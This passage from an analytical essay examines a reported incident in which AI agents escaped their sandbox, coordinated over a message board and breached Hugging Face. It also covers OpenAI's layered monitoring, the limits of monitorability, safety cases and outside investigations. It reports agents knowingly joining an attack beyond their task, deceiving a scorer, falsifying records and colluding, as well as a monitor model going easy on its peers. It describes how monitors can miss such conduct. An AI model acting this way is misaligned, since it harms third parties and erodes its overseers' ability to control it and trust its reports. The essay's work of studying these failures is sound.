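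The classifiers, the reviewing model and the reasoning monitor weren't running, so they didn't fail together in this sense. In the formula for the joint miss rate, an absent layer has a miss rate of 1, so p₁·p₂ equals p₁, and the φ term is 0 because p₂(1−p₂) is 0. A gap in coverage can be just as damaging as a perfectly correlated error, but it provides no evidence about whether the layers share blind spots. A developer can fix a gap by switching the layer on, as Anthropic could have done for the contractor chats that its classifiers didn't cover, but a shared blind spot requires a different kind of layer or better evidence.

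OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, since they would have blocked the skills the test was meant to measure. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads what agents write and alerts staff, because such a monitor wouldn't have changed the scores. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely internal use of its frontier models and their main training runs. It had expected the sandbox to contain evaluations like this one.

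The staff's decision in June was a different kind of failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The June alert had reached people who could have stopped the run, so a more accurate or more independent monitor wouldn't have helped at that point. Levinson and Pildes described something similar in Congress, where members may see an abuse and leave it alone. But nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff were protecting anyone, and they seem to have misjudged how serious the problem was.

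### Copies of one model are not separate parties

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had separate sandboxes and tasks, but their training was very similar and they tended to respond to the message board in the same way. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

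Some agents took risks that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Madison expected officials to resist one another because each had a position to defend. These agents had a comparable interest in their own scores, and many gave it up. One agent became an important coordinator, and in a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through others.

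*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the METR report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal couldn't protect Hugging Face because no agent could veto the others' actions. If a developer relies on each agent's own restraint, even a small share of agents that lack it can do the damage.

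The investigation had a related weakness. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described an attempt to tamper with Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. METR noticed no outright lies but couldn't rule them out. Goel and colleagues give another reason for caution, having found in experiments that AI judges are more lenient towards models that resemble them. METR's researchers checked samples by hand, but they say they had to defer substantially to the AI agents.

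### Monitoring what agents write as they reason

OpenAI responded by reading much more of its agents' written reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a possible problem. If the alert is of the most serious kind, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

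This rule reverses the default that applied in June, when the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. Jing's policy gate likewise treated an unanswered request as denied. When OpenAI announced the rule, the pause still depended on people, but the company was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the stages of OpenAI's monitoring as of late October. Activation probes screen ordinary traffic first. A model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines anything suspicious in more detail. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security breaches and for other signs of misconduct. For the main training runs and internal Codex use, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the reviewing model.

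As in Anthropic's final classifier design, a case that the probes fail to pass on may never reach the later stages. OpenAI limits this risk by also passing on a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless. It can also use this sample to estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the reviewing model found three real problems in the sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in total, plus any that the reviewing model would also miss.

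OpenAI tested the system on recordings of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test in that the developers knew which incident they were looking for and the recorded agents couldn't react to the new monitor. An alert also doesn't guarantee a decision to stop, as the June alert had shown.

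An incident on September 20 was a better test because it happened while the system was running. A model in training used an error in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of a November OpenAI post, reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also describes Control Room, a new system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't provided its own way to shut down a job.

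The agents' written reasoning was unusually good evidence in the July incident because they openly described their plans to deceive the scorer and showed little interest in disguising that reasoning. They did try to falsify the record of their actions. METR found false results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all of them apparently small experiments. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI's systems read a different record from the one METR received.

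Other models may not be so open, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that leaves its intention to cheat out of its reasoning is less monitorable than one that writes it down. If the probes, the reviewing model and the investigator all depend on signs that a new model no longer gives, the whole chain could become less reliable at once.

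### What OpenAI's safety cases ask of each layer

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

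The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the recommendations, most of which correspond to something that went wrong in July.

| Layer | What OpenAI recommends | What happened in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Clean up faulty tasks, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | Agents had received rewards for such attempts |
| Containment | Attack the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model can reach, and close the gaps | The shared package service offered a way out |
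| Monitoring | Watch runs live, alert a person on call, and pause the run automatically | No monitor read the agents' reasoning, and staff let an earlier run continue |
| Records | Store transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards | Agents tried to falsify or delete their records |

OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that decide its rewards. If a grader penalised the model for its reasoning, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before, and the monitor would lose its best evidence. This separation stops one layer's training from weakening another.

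Protected storage prevents later changes to records, but it wouldn't have prevented all the false results that METR found, because some were already false when the system recorded them. To detect those, an investigator needs a second record that the agent can't influence, much as Zanolini's payment monitors needed a second source for a bank account number.

In its technical report, OpenAI says that each security goal needs several independent controls. Testing each control separately isn't enough to show that they are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed's chatbot experiment showed that separate tests can overestimate what a stack will stop, so a developer also has to attack the assembled system. OpenAI's November post describes tests closer to such an attack, in which teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed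 to be isolated from. Those models may still overlook the same flaws as the model in training, especially if both come from the same base model.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the models. The developer that wants a training run to continue would also write its safety case. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the company's safety practices. Like the checks Katyal describes inside the executive branch, both belong to the organisation they check.

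### What the outside investigators could see

METR's investigation shows what outside reviewers can add and how much they depend on the company. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR's drafts described the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the main message board. METR concluded that the final data covered the great majority of the relevant activity.

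The larger set made the findings much more reliable, but the team received it because OpenAI agreed to provide it. OpenAI also didn't give METR access to the main model, so METR couldn't run new experiments on it. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether the safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would be effective. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for information on those subjects.

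METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, but METR could describe the terms of its work and say whether the removals mattered. METR said the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except in the cases it noted. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. Even without a fee, an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next investigation has a reason to be gentle.

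In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. METR itself favours broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish which training runs caused the misconduct and whether the proposed fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

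### Who should be able to stop a release

METR began its work more than two weeks after the attack ended, too late to prevent anything. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, who might see a problem while a run was still going. How much protection they provide will depend on what they can read and whom they can tell. If a company can end the arrangement at any time, its evaluators will be in much the same position as the inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed.

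A legal duty is harder to drop. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits from 2028. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state laws until Congress acts. Even a compulsory audit can be weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor, since the auditor will want to keep the client. An audit may also not affect a release unless someone has the power to act on a bad result.

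AI companies still hold most of the power to stop a release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that developers were still doing much of their safety testing themselves. They have some good reasons. In-house testers can find a weakness during training, when it is easier to fix. Raw reasoning and training methods are trade secrets, and details of unpatched software flaws would help attackers. Staff can also act much faster than an outside committee, and an order to stop a model within 35 seconds has to come from someone who is on duty and understands the system.

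Internal control did stop a release in September. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can keep a model from the public. But those faults would also have annoyed customers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Withholding a model that customers wanted but that endangered other people would be a harder test.

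Competition makes that test even harder, because a company that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. An AI-assisted news summary published on December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI has proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Monitorability would be the first check. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, but companies that write the rules together might share an interest in lenient ones.

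Giving outsiders a veto also has a drawback. If any reviewer could block a release, one mistaken or overcautious reviewer could hold back a useful model, just as one fooled monitor could block a correct payment in Zanolini's tests. Dividing the decisions would be more practical. Staff could still stop a run immediately, but after a serious breach, an outside reviewer would have to agree before the company restarted it. Delay is less dangerous at that point because the run has already stopped.

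OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, 2026, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package service. A reviewer with access to the incident records could have asked about the message board, which OpenAI's responders had known about since June 27.
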